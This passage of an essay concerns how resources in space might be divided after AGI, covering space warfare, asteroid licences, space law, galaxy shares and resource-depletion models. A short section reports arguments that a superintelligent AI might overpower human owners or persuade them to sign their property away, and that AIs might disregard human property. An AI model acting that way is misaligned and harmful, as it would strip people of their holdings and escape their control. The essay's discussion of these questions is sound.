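r = 1.22 × λL / D

where λ is the light's wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the array that sends it. Millidge imagines arrays thousands of kilometres wide hitting spots a few hundred kilometres across. With infrared light, a 1,000-kilometre array in Andromeda would produce a spot with a radius of about 30 million kilometres. Narrowing that to 300 kilometres would take an array nearly 100 million kilometres wide, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. (The critique gives a width at least a thousand times larger, which does not follow from its own formula.)

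Correcting this error would not save a planet, because Millidge's 10^35-watt beam would still be about 30 billion times as bright as sunlight on Earth when spread over the larger spot.

The critique also disputes that deflecting projectiles takes little energy. In its example, the defender has 4,000 seconds to push a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometres off course, which the critique estimates would take 10^20 joules. Yet accelerating the same projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, so the defender would use only a millionth as much energy as the attacker. Time is a bigger problem. The projectile covers one light hour in those 4,000 seconds, but light from that distance takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target, so a defender with telescopes only at home would have about 400 seconds left. Millidge's plan does include sentries far outside the galaxy, and it depends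 heavily on them.

The critique accepts that defenders probably win conflicts between galaxies, but calls Millidge's argument circular because it assumes the two sides are equally strong. That assumption matters more than the optics when an authority is trying to revise the division. An authority acting for a thousand galaxies could send waves of projectiles timed to arrive together, each splitting into many smaller ones near its target. Millidge estimates that lasers around one star could deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second, while a galaxy could launch trillions. Even if the defender spent far less energy per projectile than the attacker, it might be unable to track them all at once.

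Staying safe would also limit what a defender could get from its territory. Collectors around a star gather energy efficiently, and computers work together faster when they are close to each other, but both are easy targets. A holder would have to choose between the full benefit of its galaxy and greater safety, and a rival could force that choice without ever invading.

Weapons that nobody has invented yet could change this analysis. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that destructive power eventually outgrows any defence, much as nuclear weapons could destroy in an hour a country that took centuries to build. One example is vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Stone puts the chance that physics allows this at 50%. Nobody could dodge the bubble,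 and only galaxies that cosmic expansion had already put out of its reach would be safe. A commenter on the post replies that most of the threats it lists either have a defence or rest on doubtful physics.

Even if Stone is right, vacuum decay would leave nothing to transfer. The authority could use it only as a threat, and a holder facing eviction could make the same threat.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, says that people often tell him they are confident that defence wins in space, and that their confidence surprises him. He worries about value systems aimed only at growth and consumption. If defence does not win, neighbours of such systems could not protect themselves with a small share of their own resources and might have to join an arms race. His surprise is not an argument that attack wins, but his caution seems right,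 because Millidge's case comes from one essay about technology that nobody has built.

### Wars between stars and planets

Distance does most of the work in Millidge's argument, and the defender's advantage shrinks as the two sides get closer:

| Attacker's location | Age of aiming data when a laser arrives | How far a 1 km/s change of speed moves the target by then | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
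|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 17 light years | 280,000 years |
| Star 50,000 light years away | 100,000 years | A third of a light year | 5,600 years |
| Star 10 light years away | 20 years | 630 million km | 13 months |
| Neptune, from Earth | 8 hours | 29,000 km | 27 minutes |

Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, with defence keeping a small advantage.

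Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* goes further and argues that attackers have the advantage when the target is a planet. An enemy could quietly go to the Kuiper Belt and send one of its icy bodies towards Earth. About 70,000 of these bodies are more than 100 kilometres across, and blowing one up late in its journey would only leave fragments on the same course. The victim might also not know whom to blame, because nuclear deterrence relies on satellites and fallout to identify the attacker, whereas anyone could have sent an object from the victim's own Kuiper Belt. Branwen therefore expects each side to be tempted to strike first.

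Branwen admits that ordinary warships would do badly, because they cannot hide or carry an occupying army and a planet can build bigger weapons. He is also unsure whether an asteroid with its own lasers would get past a planet's defences. The attacker's anonymity seems doubtful too, since a society rich enough to fight such a war could probably keep watch on 70,000 objects.

In any case, an anonymous first strike does little to enforce a decision. Unlike a thief, an authority has to announce its order and give the holder time to comply, and the holder can use that time to prepare. If an asteroid did hit, it would kill the planet's inhabitants, including those who had done nothing wrong, and A would receive a ruined planet.

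Two military writers argue that attackers have the advantage in space today. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that defenders in space lack advantages they usually have on Earth, such as hiding places, fortifications and nearby supplies, and that an attacker's momentum lasts longer. It recommends that defenders counterattack at once. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* reaches a similar conclusion about conflict near Earth, partly because better surveillance and more mobile spacecraft help attackers. These arguments apply much better to satellites than to settled worlds, because a planet has factories, oceans that can absorb heat, and hundreds of metres of rock to dig into.

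A blockade would be more useful to an authority trying to revise the division, because it could leave the territory intact. An article in Nautilus suggests that one side might win an interplanetary war by cutting off supplies, bombing cargo ships and jamming radio signals until the other gives up. It also considers any Mars colony too fragile to start a war until people have fully terraformed the planet. A young colony that imports spare parts and medicine might therefore obey an order to hand over land. Van Evera notes that self-sufficient states are harder to conquer, and the same colony could refuse such an order once it made everything it needed. Settlements around other stars would probably never depend on imports, since self-replicating probes build everything from local material.

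### Would the first distribution last?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. How the systems were first allocated would then matter enormously. Giving them to whoever arrived first could keep the most powerful groups of that time in power permanently, and auctioning them could do the same for the richest groups. Even a principled procedure could make its designers' mistakes permanent.

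The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is about star systems, while Millidge's strong result is about galaxies. Within a galaxy, Millidge expects factions that arrive at about the same time to fight short wars early on, leaving one of them in control of the whole galaxy. Suppose A and B each receive half the stars in every galaxy. If Millidge is right, war could overturn the division long before a review, in favour of whoever fought better. Giving each side whole galaxies would be safer, but it would make a later revision much harder to enforce.

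For an early division to last, defence dominance would also have to last. Van Evera describes how castles protected defenders in the late Middle Ages until cannons made them vulnerable, and how trenches and machine guns protected defenders in the First World War until tanks strengthened the attack again. MacAskill accepts that such periods have always been temporary, but he thinks the next one could be permanent because people may eventually have no important weapons left to invent. Until then, an invention that favoured attack could allow others to seize early owners' territory and change the division.

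Territory can also change hands without an invasion. Van Evera counts subversion as a form of attack and notes that unpopular governments are more vulnerable to it. Millidge leaves out espionage and propaganda, and expects cyberwar to favour defenders because modern cryptography favours them. An authority unable to invade might still persuade the inhabitants to overthrow a holder who had broken the agreement, unless the holder had designed them to be loyal.

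### Protection for defaulters

If defence is strong enough to stop B from stealing A's galaxies, it is usually strong enough to stop A from collecting the galaxies that B owes. Lasers and distance hinder an approaching fleet whether or not it has a legal claim to the territory. Defence dominance therefore also lets a defaulting holder resist lawful revision.

Giving up that protection to make reviews enforceable would be a serious loss. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because each can deter the other with few weapons. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers. Neighbouring stars, where Millidge finds attack and defence closely matched, might be near the lowest point.

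Allies could give A the strength it lacks, but Van Evera points out that states do less to rescue others when they think defence is strong, because each expects that it can protect itself alone. He also notes that states wanting to preserve the existing order may need offensive forces to help others. France could have protected Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Poland in 1939 only if it had been able to attack Germany. An authority revising the division would need similar offensive forces, and every holder, including those who had kept their promises, would have reason to fear them.

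The authority could avoid the long journey by keeping armed stations in every territory from the beginning, before any holder had built defences. B would then find it much harder to refuse an order. But whoever gained control of the authority, lawfully or not, would already have weapons inside everyone's borders.

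## How do provisional claims turn into property?

If enough people come to depend on a temporary grant, courts and politicians may protect it, even though its makers meant to reopen it. The holder may therefore not need weapons to keep it.

### One licence, five steps

Suppose an international authority gives a mining company a free 20-year licence to an asteroid with enough metal for centuries. When the licence ends, the authority is supposed to decide afresh who gets the asteroid. If the authority cancelled the licence on the first day, the company would lose almost nothing.

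The company then spends $10 billion on a refinery that would be worthless anywhere else, so ending the licence now means wrecking or confiscating the refinery.

After ten years the company sells the business to a pension fund. Suppose the mine earns $2 billion a year and investors want a 5% return. The ten years left on the licence are worth about $15 billion, while a mine that ran forever would be worth $40 billion. If the fund thinks there is an 80% chance that it can keep the asteroid permanently, it will pay about $35 billion. Nearly $20 billion of that is for years the licence doesn't cover. The company keeps the profit from a licence it got for free, and the fund bears the loss if the licence ends on the agreed date.

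The fund borrows $25 billion of the price from banks, with the licence as security. If the authority lets the licence expire at the end of its term, as it said it would, that security will be worth nothing. Pensioners and bank customers who have never heard of the asteroid could then lose money.

A claim can gain legal protection one right at a time. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights*, by the US Council of Economic Advisers, describes property as a "bundle of sticks", or separate rights, such as the right to earn income from an asset, to sell it, or to stop people doing certain things nearby. The company started with the right to income. The authority added the right to sell when it approved the fund's purchase. After a rival's lander sprayed the refinery with dust, the authority also banned landings within 50 kilometres. Finally, a court ruled that the fund must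 receive compensation if the authority refuses to renew.

Each of these decisions is reasonable, and the council would probably approve of them, because investors spend more when they can predict what they will own. The council projected that clearer property rights would help raise private investment in space from $18 billion in 2019 to $46 billion a year by 2028. An authority that wants asteroids mined soon therefore has a good reason to give up its freedom to reassign them.

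Last, the holder organises to keep its claim. When the term ends, keeping the asteroid forever is worth $40 billion to the fund, while getting it back is worth only $5 to each of the world's 8 billion people. The fund will hire lobbyists, and its banks, workers and suppliers will help. Hardly anyone will campaign for $5. Space companies can already be hard to oppose. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) argues that SpaceX's political power counterbalances the technical obstacles to its plan for 100,000 satellites, such as the lack of a global system for managing space traffic.

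A claim to a galaxy could go through most of these steps before any probe arrived, because people on Earth can sell, mortgage and lobby for claims to places nobody has visited.

### What space law allows

No authority today could grant that licence. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Countries are also responsible for what their companies do there. But the treaty created no court or police force, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out, and a country can withdraw on a year's notice.

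Under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, according to New Space Economy's summary, US citizens who collect minerals in space may own, transport, use and sell them. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body, or ownership of one. Supporters often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a trawler's crew can sell the catch although nobody owns the ocean. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have effectively banned private ownership, but the United States never ratified it, and the Council of Economic Advisers notes that Russia and China are not parties either.

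The Artemis Accords extend the American reading to other countries. The United States and seven partners first signed these non-binding principles for exploring space in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also accept safety zones, areas around an operation where others are expected to give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A zone is supposed to be temporary and end when the operation does, and signatories promise to respect free access to all areas. But a mine that ran for 300 years could have a safety zone for that whole time. If the zone surrounded the only accessible ice in a crater, it might in effect keep others from using the ice.

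Membership in the Artemis Accords grew quickly in 2026. Botswana became the 68th signatory in June (NASA, 2026), and Uzbekistan became the 77th on October 19 (Shaw, 2026). The Accords do not amend the treaty, but lawyers interpreting a treaty look at how its parties apply it, so the American reading becomes harder to challenge as more governments act on it.

The United Nations is drafting its own principles. A UN working group published a consolidated draft in September, and six meetings are planned before a session in April 2027 (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). The principles would not be binding either, though Ünüvar thinks they may become the foundations of international law on space resources.

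The law still sets no threshold at which taking resources becomes appropriating the body they come from. A company that removes a tonne of metal from an asteroid leaves the asteroid for others, but if it removes the whole asteroid, it has appropriated it in any ordinary sense. Similarly, someone could fill every useful orbit around the Sun with solar collectors without claiming to own the Sun. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses would violate the treaty. He also points out the treaty's repeated phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which makes nearly all the resources in the Solar System sound like an afterthought.

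### A head start that never ends

MacAskill fears that one country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in wealth by seizing unowned resources. Rivals can normally catch up by copying the technology, but once the leader has taken most of the Solar System, they would have little left to use it on.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose two countries start with equally small space industries, one of them L years before the other. Both industries double every D years until they have claimed everything, and neither takes anything from the other. The leader ends up with a share of

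2^(L/D) / (1 + 2^(L/D))

If the industries double every year, a two-year lead gives the leader 80% of the Solar System and a five-year lead gives it 97%. If they double every 20 years, a two-year lead gives it only 52%. So MacAskill's fear depends heavily on the very fast growth he expects from an intelligence explosion. The forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* goes further and argues that whoever owns a Dyson swarm controls the future, because Earth's whole economy could not compete with one. That may well be true of a finished swarm, but a swarm takes time to build, and rivals on Earth could see the construction and threaten the builder.

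One of MacAskill's remedies is a small addition to any new space law or treaty that would make travel beyond the Solar System, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks an advocate could get a clause like this adopted without much pushback. That is plausible because nobody has yet invested in other stars, lent money against them or lobbied to protect claims to them, whereas in a few decades the same clause might threaten somebody's business.

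### Galaxies for sale

The tradable claims in *AI 2040* would be widely held at first, but *AI 2040* accepts in its epilogue that wealthy buyers would offer assets on Earth for them and end up controlling much of the cosmos. The poorest people would still be rich by 2026 standards.

The critic of *AI 2040* who likes staged release objects that this would let whoever happened to be rich when AGI arrived hold most of the universe permanently. The critic thinks lifespans are at stake, because a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy as one and could keep their owner alive about a thousand times as long.

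That multiplier is too high for an owner who lives in one place. Nothing could ever get back to Earth from most of the reachable galaxies, so an owner on Earth would gain nothing from them. An owner willing to live as separate copies in a thousand galaxies could still get the full benefit.

A better argument is that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand, and to fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The critic acknowledges that the scenario includes a similar warning, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will spend the intelligence explosion jockeying for position. The epilogue also mentions reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but the critic expects people to game any such reward.

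A commenter on the announcement post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, doubts that people would sell their shares. If everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the commenter argues, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. A rough estimate posted elsewhere online helps test this by dividing the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies, which gives a maximum price of $25,000 per galaxy. With 8 billion people, an equal share would be two and a half galaxies, worth at most about $62,500.

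A shortage of money would lower the price of galaxies but might not stop people from selling them. People who saw no use for a galaxy might take whatever they could get. The scenario in *Introducing Plan A* includes a citizen's dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person per year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. With that income, nobody would have to sell a galaxy to pay the rent, but some people might sell one to buy something that stays scarce however rich everyone becomes, such as a house on a particular street.

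The online estimate also suggests a minimum price. If buyers got all the galaxies for less than about 1% of the world's assets, or $250 per galaxy, whoever held power a thousand years later might call the auction unfair and reverse the sales. The pension fund's position was stronger because it had paid full price. Still, buyers who had held nearly all the galaxies for a thousand years would probably have a lot of influence over who was in power.

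### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic would make the shares inalienable, meaning that owners could not voluntarily give them up. They could not sell a share, use it as collateral, or transfer it indirectly, such as through a thousand-year lease. The scenario suggests a possible waiting period before people may sell, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. The critic replies that the law already stops people from selling their organs, their Social Security benefits and themselves.

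The critic cites Russia as a warning. In 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of Russian industry.

The comparison is fair about the cheap sales, but vouchers were not the only way ownership became concentrated. Some of the largest fortunes came from the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995, in which banks lent money to the government and took stakes in big oil and metals companies as security. The government did not repay the loans, and the banks or their associates bought the stakes at low prices in auctions they ran themselves. A rule against selling vouchers would not have prevented this. If governments kept some galaxies for themselves, a similar deal could concentrate ownership even if every citizen's share were inalienable.

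A ban on transferring the asteroid licence would have removed two of the five steps, because no pension fund could have bought in and no bank could have lent against it. When the term ended, the original company would still have had its refinery and its own lobbyists, but the authority could have refused to renew the licence without ruining anyone who had paid for the asteroid.

Giving every person on Earth an unsellable share is different because it creates billions of owners. If later inquiry found that one value system should have received much more, the authority would have to take galaxies from people who had always understood that their shares could not be taken away. Trade could not correct the division either, and the deal over distant galaxies in *Stratified Utopia* would be illegal if it involved selling shares. The critic doubts that shares would lie idle, since an owner could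 mine a galaxy and send the output home, but this is impossible for galaxies from which nothing can return.

A ban on transferring shares would also be hard to enforce. An owner could keep the title to a galaxy and privately promise to run it as a buyer wished, in return for a house on Earth. Inalienable shares would protect equality better than tradable ones, at least at first, but they would make a mistaken division harder to correct by consent.

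### Would property survive at all?

All of this assumes that property rights will still matter after superintelligence arrives. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects that assumption for several reasons. A superintelligent AI could overpower any owner, or it could take everything legally by persuading people to sign it away. A benevolent AI might not preserve existing fortunes either, since it would have no reason to favour whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it was built. And if there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property but not that of humans.

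A commenter answered with the biologist John Maynard Smith's model of animals competing for territory. Suppose a territory is worth 2 points and the loser of a fight loses 4. If every animal defends what it holds and gives way to whoever got there first, nobody is hurt, and each animal averages 1 point per contest because it is the owner half the time. An animal that always fights gets 2 points when its opponent gives way but averages −1 when its opponent fights back, since each is equally likely to win. Its overall average is only half a point, so respect for ownership can last without a government. The commenter suggested that AIs might honour human claims too, because breaking the rule for weak owners could weaken it for strong ones.

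But the model assumes that the two sides are about equally strong. An attacker that always wins and never gets hurt collects 2 points every time by ignoring ownership. So the model gives much better support for the idea that AIs of similar strength would respect one another's property than for the idea that they would respect property held by humans. European empires often recognised one another's colonies while taking land from the people who lived there, and their own property law survived.

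Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers the possibility that well-aligned superintelligences might level out human inequalities, either at once or after letting wealthy people enjoy their status for a generation or two. In that case, the galaxy auctions and a ban on selling shares would both matter very little.

Human owners could also lose control of cosmic resources while property law stayed in force. The online essay *Dos Capital* expresses doubt that anyone would respect property rights on the scale of galaxies, but it also points out that if the law let AIs own capital, they could earn the best returns and eventually control all of it. Humans might start with every galaxy and sell them one by one, at prices they were glad to accept, without any AI breaking a contract or seizing anything.

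## Does the prospect of revision make holders use resources faster?

A holder who cannot make a provisional claim permanent can still get most of the benefit by using up the resource before the review. Whether it does so depends largely on tenure security, meaning its confidence that it will keep the resource or be compensated for losing it. A revisable division deliberately lowers that confidence. Unlike a race for unclaimed stars, the resulting rush can happen even if the holder has no rivals nearby.

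### One stock, two periods

Suppose a holder has a stock of fuel, S, and two periods in which to use it. It uses an amount c in the first period. Then, with probability q, a review takes whatever is left and gives the holder a fixed payoff F, which does not depend on how much it has used. The holder's satisfaction from using fuel is the logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If it cares equally about both periods, it chooses c to maximise

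ln c + (1 − q) × ln(S − c) + q × F

The holder cannot change the last term, so it ignores it. At the best choice, a little extra fuel is worth the same in either period:

1/c = (1 − q)/(S − c), which gives c = S/(2 − q)

A holder who is sure of keeping the fuel uses 50% of it in the first period. That share rises to 67% if the chance of losing the fuel is 50%, and to 91% if the chance is 90%.

Compensating the holder in full for unspent stock removes the incentive to use it faster. If the authority replaces every unit it takes, the holder has S − c in the second period whatever the review decides. The probability q then no longer affects the holder's choice, and the holder goes back to using half the stock in the first period. The compensation must depend on how much is left, because a larger fixed payoff would not change the holder's choice.

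In this model, even partial compensation prevents faster use, as long as it is proportional. If the authority replaces only a quarter of each unit, the holder still uses half in the first period, because it expects to be poor later and wants to have something then.

That result depends on the logarithm. A holder who wants as much total wellbeing as possible may value the millionth unit of resources as much as the first. If such a holder gained nothing by waiting, they would use everything at once to avoid even a 1% chance of loss, unless they would be fully compensated for the loss. *Stratified Utopia* would give nearly all the distant galaxies to value systems of this kind. Holders with these values might still wait if better technology would let each unit achieve more, but with a 50% chance of loss, waiting would have to at least double what each unit achieved.

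Small risks also matter a lot over long periods. If the holder in the logarithmic model plans indefinitely and faces a constant annual chance of losing everything, its best plan is to use a fraction of the remaining stock each year equal to that chance. With a 1% annual risk, half the stock is gone in 69 years. With an annual risk of one in 10,000, half is gone in about 6,900 years, which is still very short on galactic timescales.

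### Idle land in Ghana

Farmers who rest their land face a similar choice. In Akwapim, in southern Ghana, they grow maize and cassava on a plot for about two years and then leave it fallow so the soil can recover. Local chiefs and family lineages control most of the land and allocate it according to influence and need. Farmers almost never lose a plot while crops are growing on it, but they can lose one that lies idle. Leaving land fallow is therefore like leaving fuel unspent, because the farmer gives up a harvest now for a better one later that somebody else may get.

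Goldstein and Udry (2008), in *The Profits of Power*, selected 60 married couples in each of four village clusters and interviewed each spouse 15 times over two years. They estimate that a man who held a local office, such as lineage head, had a 20% chance per year of losing a fallow plot that came from his own lineage, while a woman who held no office and farmed another lineage's land had a chance of over 40%. At those rates, the man would have a 26% chance of keeping his plot through a six-year fallow, and the woman less than 5%. Soil scientists recommend fallows of six to eight years, but the median was four.

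Office holders rested their plots almost two years longer than other people in the same household. They might have been better farmers, so Goldstein and Udry also compared plots that the same person farmed. Office holders left land from their own lineage fallow over two years longer than their other plots, which fits the idea that their influence protected them mainly within the lineage. If fallows are equally short on similar land elsewhere in Ghana, the lost output is just under 1% of the country's GDP.

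Only idle land was at risk in Akwapim, and an authority that reassigned only unused territory would create the same incentive to use it. Waldron's reasoning allows people in desperate need to take over empty galaxies, so owners who expected this would have a reason to fill those galaxies first.

Most studies find much smaller effects. Goldstein and Udry think theirs is large partly because the risk of loss was very high, around one in three per year, and partly because they looked at actual losses, while many other studies look at legal rights. *Land tenure and investment incentives* (Fenske 2011) brings together existing studies of land rights and farm investment in Africa. Those with small samples or crude yes-or-no measures of investment were less likely to find a link, so weak tests may explain some of the disagreement.

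Randomised trials give better evidence about cause and effect. *Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa*, by Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues, studied a programme in Benin that marked plot boundaries with cornerstones. Farmers shifted towards long-term investment, and women left more of their land fallow, but yields had not yet risen. The development blog GlobalDev describes the average effects in Benin as small. According to its post, only two randomised trials of land tenure were known to have been completed at the time, and neither found effects as large as the earlier studies had.

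Insecurity can also make people do more with their land. *Property-Rights and Investment Incentives* (Besley 1995) examines whether farmers in two regions of Ghana improve land to strengthen their rights to it. In Benin, women whose plots had new markers moved their work to less secure land outside the village to guard it. A holder of many galaxies might similarly send settlers first to the ones it was most likely to lose.

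### Why risk saves some oil

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, show that a risk of losing a resource works like a higher interest rate. If the interest rate is r and the annual chance of loss is π, an owner multiplies next year's income by

(1 − π)/(1 + r)

to find what it is worth today. With both at 5%, the owner behaves as if the interest rate were about 10.5%.

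To test how this affects natural resources, they built an index of ownership security from each country's type of government and record of political violence, weighting each factor by its effect on overall investment. Among 71 countries, those with less secure ownership lost forest faster between 1980 and 1985, as the two-period model predicts. A one-standard-deviation drop in security was associated with 2.3 percentage points more forest loss over the five years, about half the average change.

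Oil showed the opposite pattern. Insecure countries drilled less and extracted their known reserves more slowly. A difference in security of the same size went with a 46% difference in drilling and a 25% difference in the extraction rate. Bohn and Deacon explain this by the cost of equipment. People can clear a forest with cheap tools, but an oil producer must first pay for wells, pumps and pipelines, and it may not buy them if it expects to lose them. In their model, a new threat makes a producer pump faster with the equipment it already has but invest less in new equipment.

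Evidence from Iran, Iraq and Oman supports that explanation. Ownership there was very insecure, the level of risk changed a lot, and production rose when risk rose. However, the overall oil results disappear when each country is compared only with itself over time. The index changes little within a country, so some other difference between secure and insecure countries could explain the overall results.

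*Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* offers another explanation for the mixed evidence. Several firms may share a resource, knowing that some will lose access but not which ones. A firm that expects fewer rivals if it keeps access may have more reason to conserve the resource. The same could be true of value systems that share a star system.

### Is self-replicating industry like timber or oil?

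Self-replicating industry is like oil at first, because a holder has to build collectors and factories before it can use much of anything. It can soon become more like timber, which takes less investment to harvest, because the first machine might weigh only 30 grams and the rest can be made from local material.

While the industry is growing, each machine can either copy itself or do something else that its owner values. If the machines double in number every D years and the owner has a chance π of losing them all each year, copying raises the expected number of machines as long as

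π < 1 − 2^(−1/D)

If an industry doubles in size every 20 years, expected losses exceed growth once the annual risk of losing it passes 3.4%. If it doubles every year, the threshold is 50%. Even the highest risks in Akwapim would therefore not deter an owner from building a fast-growing industry, and the owner could then use resources quickly before a review.

Holders would still find it hard to use stars faster, because star lifting is so slow. Rushing would mainly affect their use of planets and asteroids and their decisions about how many minds to create.

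### Announcing a limit in advance

A holder may also hurry when it expects to keep the resource but lose the freedom to use it. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn makes this argument about climate policy in *The Green Paradox* (2012). If owners of coal and oil expect governments to restrict or tax fuel more heavily later, the fuel they leave in the ground becomes less valuable, so they extract more now. A policy meant to slow warming could therefore speed it up.

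In the two-period model, a holder with 100 units and no fear of losing them uses 50 in each period. If the authority announces a limit of 20 units per holder for the second period, the holder uses 80 in the first. The holder still uses all 100, so the limit saves nothing. A limit of 20 units in each period would have saved 60.

Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. A US law passed in 1990 limited sulphur pollution from power stations starting in 1995. *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) found that coal prices fell before the limits took effect, as Sinn's argument predicts, but found no evidence that power stations used more high-sulphur coal. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) studied how coal markets reacted when a US climate bill failed in 2010, and concluded that the expectation of the bill had increased emissions.

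In *Depreciating Licenses*, Weyl and Zhang (2021) cite evidence that limited-term leases distort when oil companies drill. A review date could similarly distort when holders develop their claims, especially if they expected the authority to treat developed claims more leniently than undeveloped ones.

### What does the holder think of its successor?

A holder that likes what the next holder will do with a galaxy has less reason to empty it. Costello and Grainger (2014), in *Property rights, regulatory capture, and exploitation of natural resources*, model a related problem in fishing. A regulator sets the total catch under pressure from people who hold fishing rights now, but it also gives some weight to whoever will hold them next. It discounts each year ahead by

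Φ = φ × (θ + γ(1 − θ))

where φ is the ordinary discount factor, θ is the chance that the current holders keep their rights for another year, and γ is the weight on the next holders. If γ is 1, insecurity makes no difference.

In the two-period model, γ can stand for how much a holder values its successor's use of the stock. First-period use then becomes S/(2 − q(1 − γ)), capped at the whole stock. A hostile holder has a negative γ, and at −1 it considers its successor's use as bad as its own is good.

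| Chance of losing the rest | Approves fully (γ = 1) | Indifferent (γ = 0) | Hostile (γ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| 25% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 91% | 100% |

Two value systems that both want happy minds, but disagree about which kinds are happiest, might be close to the left-hand column. A holder that expects its successor to create suffering would be in the right-hand column. Once its chance of losing reaches 50%, it saves nothing, because anything it saved would be at least as likely to do harm as good. It might burn fuel for no benefit to itself, or fill the territory with inhabitants whom nobody could justly remove.

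A holder that sincerely wants whatever is right should approve of a successor chosen by a good review, even if the review goes against the holder's present views, provided the holder trusts the review. If it thought a rival had captured the reviewing authority, the same desire could make it hostile.

Holders who want to leave planets untouched have no reason to hurry, because their goal doesn't consume resources. A review that redistributed only unspent resources could therefore take the most from these holders and nothing from those who had spent everything.

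### Compensation, limits and notice

Full compensation removes the motive to use resources faster, but it can also defeat the purpose of a revision. If value system B holds 30 units too many, and A has to give B something worth 30 units to get them, B stays as rich as before. Full compensation therefore suits a revision that changes which galaxies each side holds, but not one that corrects how much each side has. Partial compensation would transfer some wealth, but holders who value every unit equally would still hurry to use their resources.

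The authority could instead make the debt independent of how much B has left. Suppose B has 50 units and a 50% chance of owing 30 after the review. With logarithmic satisfaction, B would use only 12.5 units in the first period, half of what it would use without a review, because it might have only 20 units to cover both periods. This works only if the authority can collect the debt. A hostile holder could still use up all its resources, leaving nothing to collect.

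A limit on the rate of use would work whatever the holder's values. If each holder could use only 1% of its original stock per year, it could use no more than 20% during a 20-year wait. Someone would have to enforce the limit, and it would have to apply from the beginning so that holders could not use resources faster before it took effect.

Holders would probably press for a looser limit, and those who expected to lose their territory would have the most reason to. Costello and Grainger predict that regulators will allow larger catches when fishing rights are insecure. They tested this with data on 178 fisheries, 78 of which adopted some form of catch share, usually a right to a fixed percentage of the total catch. For a given level of fish stocks, fisheries with catch shares were exploited less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for changes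 that affected all fisheries in the same year. In their model, a regulator that favours current holders would never choose to revoke their rights.

Long notice gives inhabitants time to plan a move and a company time to recover its investment in a refinery before handing it over. But notice also makes a possible loss certain, and in the two-period model, a holder who is sure to lose whatever is left uses everything first. Twenty years' notice would be fairly safe for a star, because its holder could hardly burn it any faster. It could be disastrous for an asteroid belt if the holder's machines doubled in number every year, unless a limit on use stayed in force throughout.

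### Licences that shrink

Weyl and Zhang propose a licence that lasts forever, but whose holder loses a fixed fraction of the ownership to the authority each period. The authority auctions that fraction, and the current holder is one of the bidders. They have resources like radio spectrum and fishing rights in mind, but the same rules could apply to an asteroid.

Suppose the holder loses 10% of its licence to the authority each year and the second-highest bid is $40 billion. If the holder makes the highest bid, it pays the authority $4 billion and keeps the asteroid. If someone else does, the holder receives $36 billion for its remaining share and the authority receives $4 billion.

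Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) suggest a simpler version in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, in which the holder loses 10% to 20% a year. The holder names a price, pays that percentage of it as an annual fee, and must sell to anyone who offers the full price. Holders can lower the fee by naming a lower price, but then they risk having to sell the licence for too little.

Both versions try to solve a problem with ordinary licences. A permanent licence encourages its holder to invest, but also to demand too much from anyone who could use the resource better. A short licence makes it easy to reassign the resource but gives the holder little reason to look after it. Weyl and Zhang show that, in their model, the best rate of loss always lies between these extremes. Under a permanent licence the holder already invests the ideal amount, so investing slightly less loses almost no value, while a slightly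 lower asking price allows valuable sales to go ahead.

Such a licence would do little to stop hurried use, though. If an investment pays off n periods from now and the licence loses a fraction τ each period, the holder's incentive to make it shrinks to

(1 − τ)^(n+1)

of the ideal. At 10% a year, a holder has 31% of the ideal incentive to invest in something that pays off in 10 years, 11% if it takes 20 years, and 0.5% if it takes 50. Leaving fuel for later is an investment of this kind. A 10% rate therefore discourages saving about as much as a 10% annual chance of losing everything without payment. Weyl and Zhang find that the best rate tends to fall as investments take longer to pay off. At 0.1% a year, the incentive would still be 90% of the ideal after a century, but only 37% after a thousand years.

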